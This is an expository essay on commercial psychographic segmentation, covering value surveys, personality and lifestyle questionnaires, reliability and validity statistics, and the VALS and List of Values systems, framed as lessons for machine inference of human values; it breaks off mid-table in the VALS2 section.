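# What commercial psychographic segmentation teaches about machine inference of human values

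## What psychographic segmentation measures and how it is judged

Psychographic segmentation sorts people into groups by their values, opinions, interests or personality to predict what they will buy or how they will respond to a message. It developed in market research from the 1950s onward as a rival to demographic segmentation, which sorts people by traits such as age, sex, income and education. Researchers first used questionnaires and later added purchase records and online traces. The broader term, psychographics, covers quantitative research that places people on psychological rather than demographic dimensions. A segment is a group of people whom a model treats as alike for a particular purpose, so two people in the same segment for breakfast cereal may belong to different segments for pensions.

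Researchers infer a person's values from answers or purchases because they cannot observe values directly. This inference can go wrong in separate ways. The same person may answer differently a month later. The answers may be consistent but predict nothing that age, income or last month's purchases could not predict at lower cost. Or the profile may predict well, but the person it describes may reject it as an account of what they care about.

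### Values, attitudes, lifestyles and traits

Much of the vocabulary comes from the social psychologist Milton Rokeach. In *Value-System Segmentation*, Kamakura and Novak (1992) use his definition of a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, or one state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. Rokeach called the ways of behaving instrumental values (polite, ambitious) and the states of existence terminal values (equality, a comfortable life). His survey lists 18 values of each kind, and respondents rank the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives.

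The ranking follows from Rokeach's theory that once a person has learned a value, it takes a place in a value system, where each value has a priority relative to the rest. Most situations involve several values, and some of these conflict, as salvation and hedonic pleasure do in Kamakura and Novak's example. The person settles the conflict by priority. Learning that someone values honesty is therefore not very informative, since nearly everyone does, but people differ in what they would give up for it. However, Hollen (1967), in *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, a master's thesis that Rokeach supervised, points out that a ranking cannot show whether a person cares deeply about all the values on the list or little about any of them.

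An attitude concerns a specific object or situation, while a value applies across situations. Researchers for the European Social Survey of 2002–3 asked more than 35,000 people about one attitude, whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz compared their answers with their values. He found that people who gave high priority to conformity and tradition tended to disagree, while those who gave high priority to universalism (concern for all people and for nature) or hedonism tended to agree.

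A trait is a lasting tendency in how a person behaves or feels, whether or not they think well of it. Someone may prize creativity and have little of it, or conform by temperament without valuing conformity, which is why Schwartz words the survey questions around what a person finds important. A lifestyle is the visible pattern of how someone spends time and money, usually together with their interests and opinions. Marketers have often failed to distinguish between these terms. A woman's cycling to work fits a concern for nature, but it also fits thrift, a love of exercise or the lack of a driving license.

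### Ten values in a circle, and five traits

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that values conflict in much the same pattern everywhere. He derives ten broad values from people's biological needs, the demands of getting along with others, and what groups need to survive. He arranges them in a circle, with values that share a motivation next to each other and competing values on opposite sides. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence.

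| Region of the circle | Values | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independent thought and action; novelty and challenge |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Success by social standards; status and control |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Safety and stability; restraint; respect for custom |
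| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Welfare of people close by; welfare of everyone and of nature |

Schwartz reports that samples from 67 nations support the structure. Individuals differ considerably in which values they put first, but the same oppositions recur. Researchers in 18 countries also added local values they thought the list might lack, and these grouped with the existing ten. Schwartz concedes that no test can settle whether the list is complete.

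The circle allows a more precise prediction than a single correlation would. If a behavior goes most strongly with one value and most strongly against another, its relations with the remaining eight should fall in order between them. The circle also identifies which values conflict, and so where Rokeach's priorities should matter. In one laboratory game, 90 students could each give up a little money so that an anonymous partner gained a lot. Among students who ranked high on benevolence and low on power, 87% did so, compared with 35% to 43% in each of the other three combinations. Students with high benevolence gave more often only if they also ranked low on power. The groups were small, but the gap is large, and a researcher who had measured benevolence alone would have missed most of it.

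Personality psychologists instead derived their standard set of traits, the Big Five, by collecting ratings of people on many descriptive words and looking for ratings that rise and fall together. The five broad traits are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low mood). Each is a scale on which everyone has a position, so the Big Five are not five types of person. They are not goals either, since many people score high on neuroticism but hardly anyone aspires to it.

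### From scores to segments

An analyst can fix the segments in advance. With the List of Values, a public survey of nine values, the analyst can assign each respondent to a segment by the value they rank first. This rule is easy to apply and to repeat on a new sample, but it ignores the other eight ranks. Kamakura and Novak object that it abandons Rokeach's idea of values as an ordered system, and that an error in one answer can put a respondent in the wrong segment.

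The alternative is to let a statistical procedure find the groups. In k-means clustering, a common method, the analyst chooses the number of groups. The program places that many center points among the respondents' scores, assigns each respondent to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. If the analyst asks for five clusters, the program produces five, even when the scores vary continuously and form no separate groups. The analyst then names the clusters. Yankelovich and Meer (2006), in *Rediscovering Market Segmentation*, mention High-Tech Harry and Joe Six-Pack. A vivid name is not evidence that a group exists, so someone has to check whether the same clusters appear in a fresh sample.

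### What a correlation is worth, for a group and for one person

Researchers usually report success as a correlation, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive one). With a single predictor, the square of the correlation is R², the share of the variance between people that the predictor accounts for. A correlation of 0.20 therefore accounts for 4% of the variance. That looks like failure, and William Wells found many correlations no larger in his 1975 review of psychographics.

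But take 200 people, half of whom buy a product, and divide them into equal groups by their score on some value. Suppose 60 of the 100 high scorers buy and 40 of the 100 low scorers do. The correlation between group and purchase is

(60 × 60 − 40 × 40) / (100 × 100) = 0.20.

This 4% can fairly be described in two ways. An advertiser who shows an advertisement only to high scorers reaches 50% more buyers per person than one who shows it only to low scorers. But someone predicting whether a particular high scorer will buy is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

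The correlation also depends on the base rate, the share of the whole population that shows the behavior. If only 4 of the 200 people buy, and all four are high scorers, the correlation is only 0.14 and R² only 0.02, even though no division into two equal groups could do better. The advertiser can drop the low-scoring half of the audience without losing a customer, but 96 of the remaining 100 people will still not buy.

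Figures of that size set off a dispute in the journal *Management Science*. Morrison (1973), in *Evaluating Market Segmentation Studies*, observed that virtually all empirical segmentation work had failed by the standard of R², with values of 0.01 and 0.02 not uncommon, and argued that the standard was wrong. A model may capture a family's average purchasing well and still have an R² near zero, because what a family buys in any short period varies by chance around its average. A later article, *Criteria for Market Segmentation Studies*, generalized Morrison's model and concluded that a correctly specified study should reach an R² above roughly 0.5, so many of the earlier studies had specified their models badly. The disagreement is about whether the models described average behavior. Under either view, a marketer could not have used them to predict what one family would buy the next week.

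### Is the measurement stable?

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. In 1966 Rokeach and colleagues had 210 psychology students rank twelve terminal and twelve instrumental values, then rank them again seven weeks later. Hollen reports a median correlation of 0.65 between students' first and second rankings on both lists. For comparison, Hollen calculated that a student whose twelve values each moved three places would have a correlation of 0.62. Some students' first and second rankings were negatively correlated.

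Hollen suspected that the wording was vague and added a short definition to each value for a second group of 218 students, but also changed some of the values. The terminal list's reliability barely rose (to 0.69), and the instrumental list's fell (to 0.62). After seeing these results, Hollen suggested that favorable definitions make every value attractive, so choosing among them is harder. Students' highest and lowest choices were much more stable than the middle ones. On the first terminal list, the value a student had ranked first typically moved about half a place, and the one ranked sixth moved about two and a half. This gives some support to segmenting people by top value alone.

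A retest alone cannot show whether answers changed because the instrument was poor or because people's values changed. Here most of the change probably came from the instrument. An older values test, which asks about concrete preferences, gave retest correlations near 0.50 for 446 adults after twenty years. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but it would be odd if students' values shifted nearly as much in seven weeks as adults' values did in two decades. Hollen concluded that the rankings were reliable enough to tell groups apart but not for correlations between individuals.

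Unreliability also shrinks every correlation that a researcher can observe, an effect known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose a value and a purchase truly correlate at 0.5, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and the purchase record, which covers only a few weeks, has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.32. Measurement error alone cuts the variance explained from 25% to 10%. Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the correlation with perfect instruments, as Hollen did in raising a correlation of 0.20 to 0.33. The corrected figure may be useful to a theorist, but a marketer has only the imperfect questionnaire, and the uncorrected figure reflects how well it predicts purchases.

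### Does it predict individuals better than demographics or past behavior?

Predictive validity is how well a measurement forecasts behavior that it was not built from. Its forecasts should be compared with those from information the marketer already has, some of which overlaps with values. In the European survey, age correlated at 0.33 with tradition and at −0.37 with stimulation, so a stimulation score might predict motorcycle sales merely because young people tend to score higher. Researchers therefore hold demographic variables constant. Schwartz reports that among 1,244 French respondents, political activism correlated at −0.31 with security values, and at −0.22 after controlling for age, gender, education, income and marital status. Its correlation with universalism barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.26.

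The strongest evidence in the same paper comes from the 2001 Italian election. Among some 2,800 adults from the Rome region, voting for the center-right correlated positively with security (0.20) and power (0.14) and negatively with universalism (−0.28), with gender, age, income and education held constant. Each demographic variable on its own correlated with the vote at less than 0.08. Values also explained almost three times as much of the variance in voting as the Big Five did. Values therefore predicted the vote better than demographics, although even −0.28 corresponds to only about 8% of the variance. An election is also a favorable case, because the two coalitions campaigned on security, equality and tolerance, and consumer brands such as soaps seldom differ in that way.

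Past behavior is a harder benchmark for value scores to beat than age and income. Yankelovich and Meer argue that attitudes, values and stated preferences are less predictive than what customers have done, such as how heavily they use a product or how often they switch brands. The two were consultants with their own method to promote, but a value score is still worth its cost only if it improves on predictions from purchase history. A comparison with age and income alone does not show this.

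### Does the person accept it as a description of what they value?

A profile can be stable and predictive and still be labeled incorrectly. Hollen cites an example from a fellow researcher at Michigan State that two people may share an interest in civil rights because of entirely different values. A test that counts interests would give them the same score, and that score might predict quite well which magazines they read.

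One check is to ask the people being described. When the psychologists Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport compared scores on their 1931 values test with self-ratings and judges' ratings, the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.69. They attributed the low correlations to raters not understanding the test's categories. That may be right, but the makers of a bad test would give the same explanation. Self-reports are also limited because people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another (Schwartz, 2022). Almost anyone will agree with a vague, flattering portrait, so agreement is stronger evidence when the person has also seen a rival portrait and rejected it. A seller may not care about these problems as long as the forecasts are accurate, but they become hard to ignore once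 someone proposes to act on the person's behalf.

### Why demographics no longer seemed enough

The commercial case for psychographic segmentation dates from 1964, when the market researcher Daniel Yankelovich published "New Criteria for Market Segmentation" in the *Harvard Business Review*. Yankelovich argued that age, sex, education and income were no longer enough to support a marketing strategy, and that values, tastes and preferences were more likely to influence purchases. He advised companies to look for the segments receptive to their brand and type of product. Yankelovich and Meer later explained that, by the early 1960s, many people without much education had become affluent and others with sophisticated tastes had become careful about price, so people's purchases no longer corresponded to their age and income.

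In *Market Segmentation*, Bass, Tigert and Lonsdale (1968) disputed the claim that demographics had failed, at least for grocery products. They argued that a segmentation should be judged by the behavior of groups. By that test, income and education could still be useful to a grocer, even if they revealed little about a single household. Yankelovich had wanted the new segments to guide not only advertising but also which products a company developed, what it charged and where it sold them. For those decisions, the company needed to know why customers with the same income wanted different things.

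## Personality tests and lifestyle questionnaires, 1959 to 1975

Some market researchers had begun looking for those reasons several years before Yankelovich's article, using personality inventories that psychologists had already written. These are long questionnaires whose answers add up to scores on a set of traits or needs. The best-known early studies used the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, which covers fifteen needs, including achievement, order and dominance. For each item, the respondent chooses between two statements that sound about equally flattering. The test has nothing to do with shopping, so if its scores had predicted purchases well, marketers could have used one test for every product.

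### Personality inventories and brand choice

Koponen (1959), in *Relating personality characteristics to purchasing*, proposed that marketers compare personality scores with purchases, as they already did with age and income. The advertising agency J. Walter Thompson had scores on the Edwards personality test for nearly 9,000 members of its consumer panel, who also reported their purchases. Men who smoked scored above average on the needs for achievement and aggression. But in a sample that large, chance alone would rarely produce even a correlation of 0.03, so a statistically significant relation could still be much too weak to help an advertiser.

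Evans (1959), in *Psychological and Objective Factors in The Prediction of Brand Choice*, tried to tell Ford owners from Chevrolet owners by personality. The two cars were close rivals, but people in the trade thought their buyers had different personalities. A shortened Edwards test, taken by 140 people who had bought their cars between 1955 and 1958, did not separate the two groups. Charles Winick, who re-examined the study, reports that eighteen psychologists saw the test profiles of ten owners and could not accurately say which car each one drove. He also reports that age, education and income did not distinguish the owners, at least in the Illinois suburb of Park Forest. Owners did tend to credit whichever car they had with meeting the needs they valued most, so they could have given a researcher a convincing psychological reason for their choice, even though their needs did not predict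 the brand.

Evans's result does not rule out a weak relation. With 140 people, a correlation must be about 0.17 or larger to be distinguishable from chance, and many of the correlations that later researchers reported were smaller. Ford and Chevrolet also sold much the same kind of car. Weisenberger (1977), in *Generalized Market Segments*, a doctoral dissertation that reviews this literature, cites a 1972 comparison of Volkswagen buyers with buyers of the Maverick, a compact Ford. The two groups were alike demographically but differed on personality measures related to venturesomeness.

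The Advertising Research Foundation's *Are there consumer types?* (1964) applied the approach to toilet tissue, a product that nearly every household buys repeatedly. That gave the researchers many purchases to analyze, but there is no obvious reason why a need for dominance would affect them. According to Weisenberger, the Foundation and a later team that used the same data tried to explain brand loyalty for a variety of products, but personality and socioeconomic variables together accounted for at most 10% of the variation. *How Personality Makes a Difference*, a retrospective article from the advertising industry, also estimates that personality directly explains at best about 10% of the variance in behavior.

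By 1971 there were dozens of such studies. The consumer researcher Harold Kassarjian reviewed them and summed up the results as "equivocal". A few found a strong relationship, a few found none, and in the great majority any correlation was so weak as to be questionable or meaningless.

Kassarjian and others blamed part of the failure on general psychological inventories, and studies with questions written for the purpose had more encouraging results. Another explanation was that personality matters only in some circumstances. In a 1971 study of cigarette brands, Joseph Fry explained much more of the variation in choices by treating personality as a moderator, a variable that changes how strongly other variables affect behavior. For example, if confident people follow their own taste and anxious people follow their friends, confidence may not correlate with any brand but may still determine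 whether a person's taste or their friends' choices better predict what they buy. But researchers can try many such combinations, and some will fit by chance.

### Activities, interests and opinions

Researchers who wanted questions closer to daily life developed the activities, interests and opinions (AIO) questionnaire. An activity is an observable action, such as camping. An interest is the excitement that accompanies continuing attention to a subject, and an opinion is a stated attitude, belief or value. Respondents typically rate their agreement with a long list of short statements. William Lazer introduced the idea of lifestyle to marketing in 1963, and segmentation studies began using it in the mid-1960s. In 1966 Edgar Pessemier and Douglas Tigert found that scales built from AIO items predicted consumer behavior better than standard demographic or personality scales did.

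The best-known illustration comes from Wells (1975), a critical review of psychographics by a researcher at an advertising agency. Wells compared 141 men who spent at least $11 a year on shotgun ammunition with 395 who bought none. The buyers were younger, more often manual workers and more likely to live in the country. The table gives some of their answers to the lifestyle questions.

| Statement | Buyers who agree | Non-buyers who agree |
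|---|---|---|
| I like hunting | 88% | 7% |
| I like fishing | 68% | 26% |
| There should be a gun in every home | 56% | 10% |
| I like war stories | 50% | 32% |
| I would do better than average in a fist fight | 38% | 16% |
| I read the newspaper every day | 51% | 72% |

The first row is of little use because a company that sells shotgun shells already knows that its customers hunt. The last three rows could change where it advertises, since they suggest that a newspaper is a poor place for its ads and an adventure story is a better setting. Neither conclusion follows from the buyers' age or occupation. Chance does not plausibly explain the larger gaps, because in groups of this size it would ordinarily produce a gap of at most about nine points on one question. But a researcher who asks 300 questions should expect about 15 gaps that large even if the groups do not really differ, so the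 smaller differences in a long table deserve less trust.

The profile is also much better at describing buyers as a group than at identifying individual buyers. About 54 of the 141 buyers expected to do well in a fight, but so did about 63 of the 395 non-buyers, so most of the men who gave that answer bought no ammunition. The sample also had a far higher share of heavy buyers than the general population, where guessing from this answer that a man buys ammunition would be wrong even more often.

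Researchers disagreed about how specific to the product the statements should be. One study of stomach remedies used statements such as "If you overeat, you deserve to suffer afterward." Weisenberger found that most researchers favored specific statements because they are more likely to give good results. Wells pointed out that they can also produce circular findings, such as that heavy users of ski resorts enjoy vigorous outdoor sports in cold weather, especially skiing. General statements avoid this problem and let a company compare studies of different products, follow changes over time, and use old data to answer questions nobody had thought of when it was collected.

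Lifestyle questionnaires could also distinguish between customers whose purchases looked the same. Wells suggested that people who use a lot of mouthwash may include some who want to prevent colds and others who want sweeter breath. The two groups need different advertisements, but a record of how much mouthwash each household buys would not show which group it belongs to.

### Wells's assessment in 1975

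By 1975 researchers had published a large literature on psychographics without agreeing on what the term meant. Wells found 32 definitions in 24 articles. Some researchers meant personality traits, while others meant activities, values or the benefits buyers wanted from a product. Success with one kind of measurement is therefore weak evidence that the others work.

On reliability, Wells drew on studies that had given people the same questions six months apart. Single items varied widely in how well they repeated, and scales that combined several items were generally steadier. This is what measurement theory predicts, because accidental errors in separate answers partly cancel when a researcher adds them up. If a scale has *k* items that correlate with one another at *r* on average, its reliability is

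*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Four items that correlate with one another at only 0.4 make a scale with a reliability of about 0.73. The shotgun profile consists of single items, so it describes the group more reliably than it describes any one man in it.

Wells found that correlations between psychographic scores and consumer behavior were mostly between −0.20 and +0.20. They rose into the 0.20s and 0.30s when the trait had some evident link to the product. This supports Kassarjian's explanation for the failures of the 1960s, since the Edwards test had no such link to cars or toilet tissue. But even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variance.

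The most impressive figures were multiple correlations in the 0.50s and 0.60s. A multiple correlation measures how closely behavior matches a weighted combination of several scores. Squared, these figures mean the scores accounted for between a quarter and almost half of the variance, several times what the personality inventories achieved. But regression sets the weights to fit the people in the sample as closely as possible, so it fits chance variation along with any real pattern. Suppose 301 people answer 75 questions unrelated to what they buy. On average, a regression on all 75 answers will still account for 75/300, or 25%, of the variance in their purchases, which corresponds to a multiple correlation of about 0.50.

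The remedy is to set aside data from some people, called a holdout sample, while choosing the questions and weights, and then apply the finished formula to them without adjusting it. In the example, the correlation would fall to around zero. If the relation were real, the correlation would fall but remain above zero. Without this check, a multiple correlation of 0.55 may reflect a good model or merely a long questionnaire. The number of respondents and the number of questions considered, including any the researcher tried and dropped, therefore matter as much as the correlation itself.

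### Segments that do not repeat

Wells was similarly concerned that clusters can look convincing and still fail to appear in another sample. They look convincing partly because the analyst can nearly always think of a type of person who would give a cluster's average answers. Wells recommended dividing the sample in half at random, clustering each half separately, and keeping only the segments that appear in both.

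This test catches clusters that depend on a few unusual respondents, but passing it does not prove that the segments are natural types. If people vary smoothly from cautious to adventurous, a program set to find two clusters will cut the range near the middle in both halves of the sample. Two people just either side of the cut will still be more like each other than like the extreme members of their own segments. A marketer may find the division useful, but it is misleading to assume that a person near the boundary has the outlook of the segment's typical member.

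Splitting a small sample leaves too few people in each half, a problem that *Assessing the Reliability of Psychographic Analyses* addressed in 1983. The article notes that users doubted whether the segments were real, and it recommends the jackknife, in which the researcher repeats the analysis many times, leaving out a different small part of the sample each time. If a lifestyle dimension changes greatly when a few people are left out, it depends too much on them. Each repetition uses nearly the whole sample, so the method works with fewer respondents than a split-half test. It cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample.

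A stable scale may also measure something other than what its name suggests. Agreement with statements about bargain hunting might reflect a love of thrift or a shortage of money. John Lastovicka addressed this problem in a 1982 article on validating lifestyle traits. The standard check is to measure several traits, each by more than one method. Two measures of thrift should agree with each other, and more closely than either agrees with a measure of a different trait, such as sociability. *On the Reliability of Psychographic Research* (Edris and Meidan, 1990) reported encouraging signs in how consumer researchers handled measurement accuracy.

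Even distinct segments may not differ in what they buy. Weisenberger gave 75 general items on activities, interests and opinions (AIO) to women from clubs and civic organizations around Terre Haute, Indiana, and clustered their answers. The segments had very different lifestyles but similar demographics, and they hardly differed in their use of soft drinks, breakfast cereals, bath soap and pain relievers. Whether the segments saw these products differently depended on the scoring. They showed no difference when Weisenberger scored each woman's association of a quality with a product from 0 to 4, but they differed significantly when Weisenberger scored the same answers from −2 to +2.

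Weisenberger concluded that marketers should segment each product's market separately. The women were not a random sample, and the products were cheap and familiar, so the study cannot show that general lifestyles never matter. But anyone judging the segments by their vivid profiles would have expected them to shop differently.

### Group differences and individual prediction

The best defense of segmentation against these low correlations comes from Bass and colleagues, who argued that the right test is how groups behave. They objected that earlier researchers had relied on regression, which measures how well a model accounts for each individual's behavior. They were defending segmentation by income, age and occupation, but the same argument applies to psychographic segments.

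Novak, de Leeuw and MacEvoy (1992), in *Richness Curves for Evaluating Market Segmentation*, use an invented example to show when the defense succeeds. Three segmentation schemes each divide 400 consumers into eight equal segments. In each scheme, about 42% of consumers use the product and R² is 0.08. The best segment is 74% users in one scheme but only 54% in another, where most of the difference between segments comes from two with unusually few users. An advertiser looking for a small, promising audience would do well with the first scheme and gain little from the second. Bass and colleagues were therefore right that a low R² can conceal a group worth targeting.

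The advertiser still has to be sure that the segment that looks best in a survey really is the best. Novak and colleagues give the example of two segments in which half the members use a product, but a survey happens to find 40% in one and 60% in the other. A marketer who picks the second will expect an advantage of ten points over the average and get none. This error grows with more segments and shrinks with larger samples. In simulations with twelve segments, choosing the tenth of the market that appeared to have the highest share of users overstated that share by about six percentage points on average. A statistical correction based on repeated resampling removed only about half of the error. Novak and colleagues also caution that a segment with many users may have little room for growth or be hard to reach.

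Even if the 74% is accurate, the defense works for the advertiser only because it can ignore the other seven segments and loses little money on advertisements wasted on the remaining 26%. A system that must decide what each person wants cannot ignore any segment, and its errors harm the people it misjudges. In the same scheme, its best policy is to treat everyone in the two segments with the highest proportions of users as a user and everyone else as a non-user. It would be wrong about 141 of the 400 people, compared with 169 if it ignored the segments and assumed that nobody used the product. The segmentation that almost doubles the advertiser's rate of success therefore reduces the system's errors by only a sixth.

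One reply is Morrison's point that purchases over a short period vary by chance around a lasting average. Suppose half of all households buy one packet of something a month on average and half buy three, with purchases falling at random. Even a perfect model of these averages would account for only a third of the variance in one month's purchases, but 86% of the variance in a year's. *Criteria for Market Segmentation Studies* includes a way to estimate a model's correlation with long-run behavior from short observations. However, a longer record averages out only the chance variation in each person's behavior. If someone has always wanted something different from the rest of their segment, the segment's average will be just as wrong about them after a year.

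## VALS and the List of Values

Weisenberger advised marketers to segment each product's market separately, but the best-known psychographic system, Values and Lifestyles (VALS), divided all American adults into the same nine types whatever a client was selling. SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, launched VALS in 1978 and treated its scoring as proprietary. Academic researchers offered a public alternative, the List of Values (LOV), which consists of nine short phrases. Between 1986 and 1992, people with a stake in each system published comparisons of the two. Which system predicted better depended on whether the researchers took age and income into account and on what they meant by predicting well.

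### Mitchell's nine types

The social scientist Arnold Mitchell led the work at SRI. According to *The Framework*, a later description of VALS by the company that sold it, Mitchell wanted to explain why American society had fragmented in the 1960s and what that meant for the economy. Marketers then encouraged him to develop the model into a tool for them.

Mitchell drew on theories by the psychologist Abraham Maslow and the sociologist David Riesman. Maslow held that people attend first to basic needs such as food and safety, then to belonging and esteem, and only then to realizing their potential. Riesman distinguished people who follow goals they absorbed early in life from people who take their cues from those around them. Mitchell ranked people using Maslow's order and divided the middle ranks using Riesman's contrast. People whose poverty leaves them little choice are at the bottom.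 The outer-directed, who are guided by what others will think, come next, followed by the inner-directed, who act on private needs and desires. A few people at the top combine both orientations.

The table gives the nine types with their shares of the adult population in SRI's surveys of 1980 and 1981.

| Group | Type | Typical member | 1980 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need-driven | Survivor | Very poor, often old, without hope of improvement | 4% | 4% |
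| Need-driven | Sustainer | Near poverty, angry, determined to get ahead | 7% | 7% |
| Outer-directed | Belonger | Conventional, wants to fit in | 35% | 39% |
| Outer-directed | Emulator | Ambitious, imitates Achievers | 9% | 8% |
| Outer-directed | Achiever | Successful, hard-working, fond of comfort | 22% | 20% |
| Inner-directed | I-Am-Me | Young, impulsive, in transition | 5% | 3% |
| Inner-directed | Experiential | Seeks direct experience and inner growth | 7% | 6% |
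| Inner-directed | Societally Conscious | Supports causes, often lives simply | 9% | 11% |
| Combined | Integrated | Joins outer and inner direction | 2% | 2% |

SRI described the ladder as a scale of psychological maturity. People who climb it keep the values of earlier stages and add new ones, so the most mature have the widest range of reactions. Most people who move at all rise only a level or two in their lives.

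VALS ranks people as well as describing them, and the ranking closely follows social position. Poverty and lack of education define the lowest type. SRI reported that members of minorities made up 24% of Emulators but only 5% of Achievers, whom it considered psychologically more advanced. It placed "the Lincolns and Jeffersons and Einsteins" at the top. A Belonger who read the description of their type might accept the part about family, church and tradition but object to being called less mature than an Achiever. No survey could settle that disagreement, because it is about which way of living is better.

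SRI did not expect everyone to develop in this order. It thought that someone who grew up in a strongly inner-directed family, or in what it called the great inner-directed cultures of the East, would mature by moving toward outer direction. Critics later found VALS too closely tied to American culture for international use.

### How SRI classified people

Mitchell's types came from theory, so SRI needed a way to assign people to them. In 1980 it surveyed 1,635 Americans and their partners. Mitchell used the results to find attitude and demographic questions that separated the types, and to weight each one. A client could then add this shorter set of questions to its own survey and learn each respondent's type.

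Novak and colleagues describe a version of VALS with 30 questions. Twenty-two were about social attitudes, such as whether Communists should be banned from running for mayor, and the other eight were demographic or political. It sorted people into eight groups rather than nine, and each group contained between 2.3% and 36.8% of respondents.

The demographic questions in VALS limit what its findings can show about values. If a formula uses income to decide who is an Achiever, finding that Achievers are affluent is not a discovery. Finding that they buy expensive cars may not be one either, since people with high incomes buy more expensive cars whatever their values. An outsider could separate the effects of income and values only by knowing how much weight each question had, and SRI did not publish the weights.

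The share of Belongers rose by four percentage points between 1980 and 1981, which is probably too much to be sampling error alone. SRI attributed the growth to the recession, saying that people retreat to what is safe and familiar and will not put up with show-off lifestyles. But if a value is an enduring belief, it is surprising that so many adults would change their values in eighteen months. They may have changed only their answers to questions about society. The surveys also hide any movement in opposite directions, because they give only each type's share of the population. To find out how often the system gave the same person the same type, SRI would have had to classify the same people twice, as Rokeach did with his rankings.

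Advertising agencies took up VALS at once despite these doubts, and Mitchell's book *The Nine American Lifestyles* became a best seller in 1983. *Advertising Age* called the system "one of the ten top market research breakthroughs of the 1980s". Part of its appeal was probably practical. Copywriters find it easier to write for a Belonger than for a respondent with a score of 0.4 on a conformity scale, and a company that used the same nine types for every product could learn more about them each year.

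### Nine phrases anyone could use

The consumer psychologist Lynn Kahle and others developed the List of Values at the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center. They shortened Rokeach's list of 18 terminal values to nine by dropping values that did not apply to all of life's major roles and by merging others or making them more general. Only two items, self-respect and a sense of accomplishment, are the same as Rokeach's.

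Respondents usually pick their two most important values and rate all nine on a nine-point scale. Kamakura and Novak report how many of the 1,331 respondents in a national survey put each value first, with excitement and fun combined, as Kahle had suggested.

| Most important value | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Self-respect | 22.1% |
| Security | 18.8% |
| Sense of accomplishment | 18.2% |
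| Warm relationships with others | 16.4% |
| Self-fulfillment | 11.2% |
| Excitement, or fun and enjoyment | 5.8% |
| Sense of belonging | 3.9% |
| Being well respected | 3.6% |

A researcher needs no license or scoring service to produce such a table. *Using the List of Values (LOV) to Understand Consumers* (Kahle and Kennedy, 1988) describes the procedure and discusses how to analyze the answers. Another researcher can therefore repeat a published result, or score the same answers differently to see whether the result changes.

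The short list has drawbacks, however. It doesn't define its values, and Kamakura and Novak suspected that some people read "warm relationships" as deep, lasting bonds and others as friends to have fun with. It also leaves out values that concern society as a whole, because its developers considered personal values more relevant to consumers. Someone who cares most about equality or world peace has to choose something else. This may do little harm in a study of breakfast cereal, but it could matter in a study of voting, because concern for all people and for nature was the strongest of the value predictors in Schwartz's study of the Italian election.

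### LOV against VALS

Kahle, Beatty and Homer (1986), in *Alternative Measurement Approaches to Consumer Values*, compared the two systems and concluded that LOV predicted consumer behavior better, even though it had only nine phrases and VALS was a commercial product with 30 questions. They acknowledged that using only each person's top value probably weakened LOV, so the full list might do better still. But Kahle had helped develop LOV, so the finding needed independent confirmation.

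*On Comparing Alternative Segmentation Schemes* (Novak and MacEvoy, 1990) repeated part of the comparison to see whether the findings held, then examined how standard demographic variables affected both systems. Bruce MacEvoy was a senior research psychologist at SRI, which had developed VALS. The data came from a national probability sample of 2,591 adults, with an effective sample of 1,406. In a probability sample, each member of the population has a known chance of selection, so the results represent the country much better than a survey of whoever is easy to reach.

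In a later comparison, LOV alone predicted less well than VALS, and it did better only when demographic variables were added. The earlier finding in LOV's favor therefore depended on the data each system could use. VALS scoring already combined demographic questions with attitudes, while LOV had only its nine phrases. Adding demographics to LOV gave it information that the VALS formula had compressed into a handful of types.

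The demographic variables probably account for much of that combination's advantage, because LOV alone predicts little. Kamakura and Novak used the same survey to see how well a person's top LOV value predicted the answers to 138 questions about activities and interests. On average, it accounted for 1.2% of the variance. They note that their results were of the same order of magnitude as Novak and MacEvoy's, and smaller than those Kahle and colleagues had reported.

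A fair test of whether values matter starts with the demographic model and asks how much the prediction improves when the researcher adds values:

gain from values = R² of demographics and values together − R² of demographics alone

Suppose that demographics alone account for 6% of the variance in a purchase, VALS alone for 7%, and the two together for 8%. A company that already knows its customers' ages and incomes gains only two points by buying VALS, because demographics account for most of the same variance. The company should use that two-point gain to decide whether VALS is worth paying for.

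The overlap does not come only from demographic questions in the scoring. Kamakura and Novak also sorted people into four groups using all their answers to LOV, which does not ask about age. Group membership accounted for 12% of the variance in age and 9.9% of the variance in education, but an average of only 2.2% for the 138 activities and interests. Part of the link between values and behavior may therefore reflect differences between generations.

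This baseline may be too strict if the aim is to explain behavior. Age may influence purchases by changing what people value, in which case holding age constant removes part of the effect of values. But someone deciding whether to add a values questionnaire to an existing database needs to know whether it would improve predictions, and for that purpose it does not matter why age predicts the purchase.

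### VALS2: from values to personality

By the late 1980s VALS was also becoming less accurate at predicting consumer behavior as attitudes changed, according to *The Framework*. As the Cold War faded, for example, the same answer to the question about Communists could come to indicate something different about the person who gave it, but a formula with fixed weights would still score it the same way.

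From 1986 to 1989 a team from SRI, Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, built a replacement, which SRI launched as VALS2. The team decided that personality is more stable than shared values and beliefs, and that it affects purchases more directly than social trends do. The team also largely gave up the idea that people progress toward maturity.

The new system places people on two dimensions. One is primary motivation, which can be ideals, achievement or self-expression. The other is resources, which include money and education but also energy, self-confidence, leadership, vanity and a taste for novelty. Each motivation has a high-resource segment and a low-resource one. Another segment at the top has enough resources to act on all three motivations, and one at the bottom has too few to show any of them. The vendor's later names for the eight segments are as follows.

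| Resources | Ideals | Achievement | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Innovators | Innovators | Innovators |
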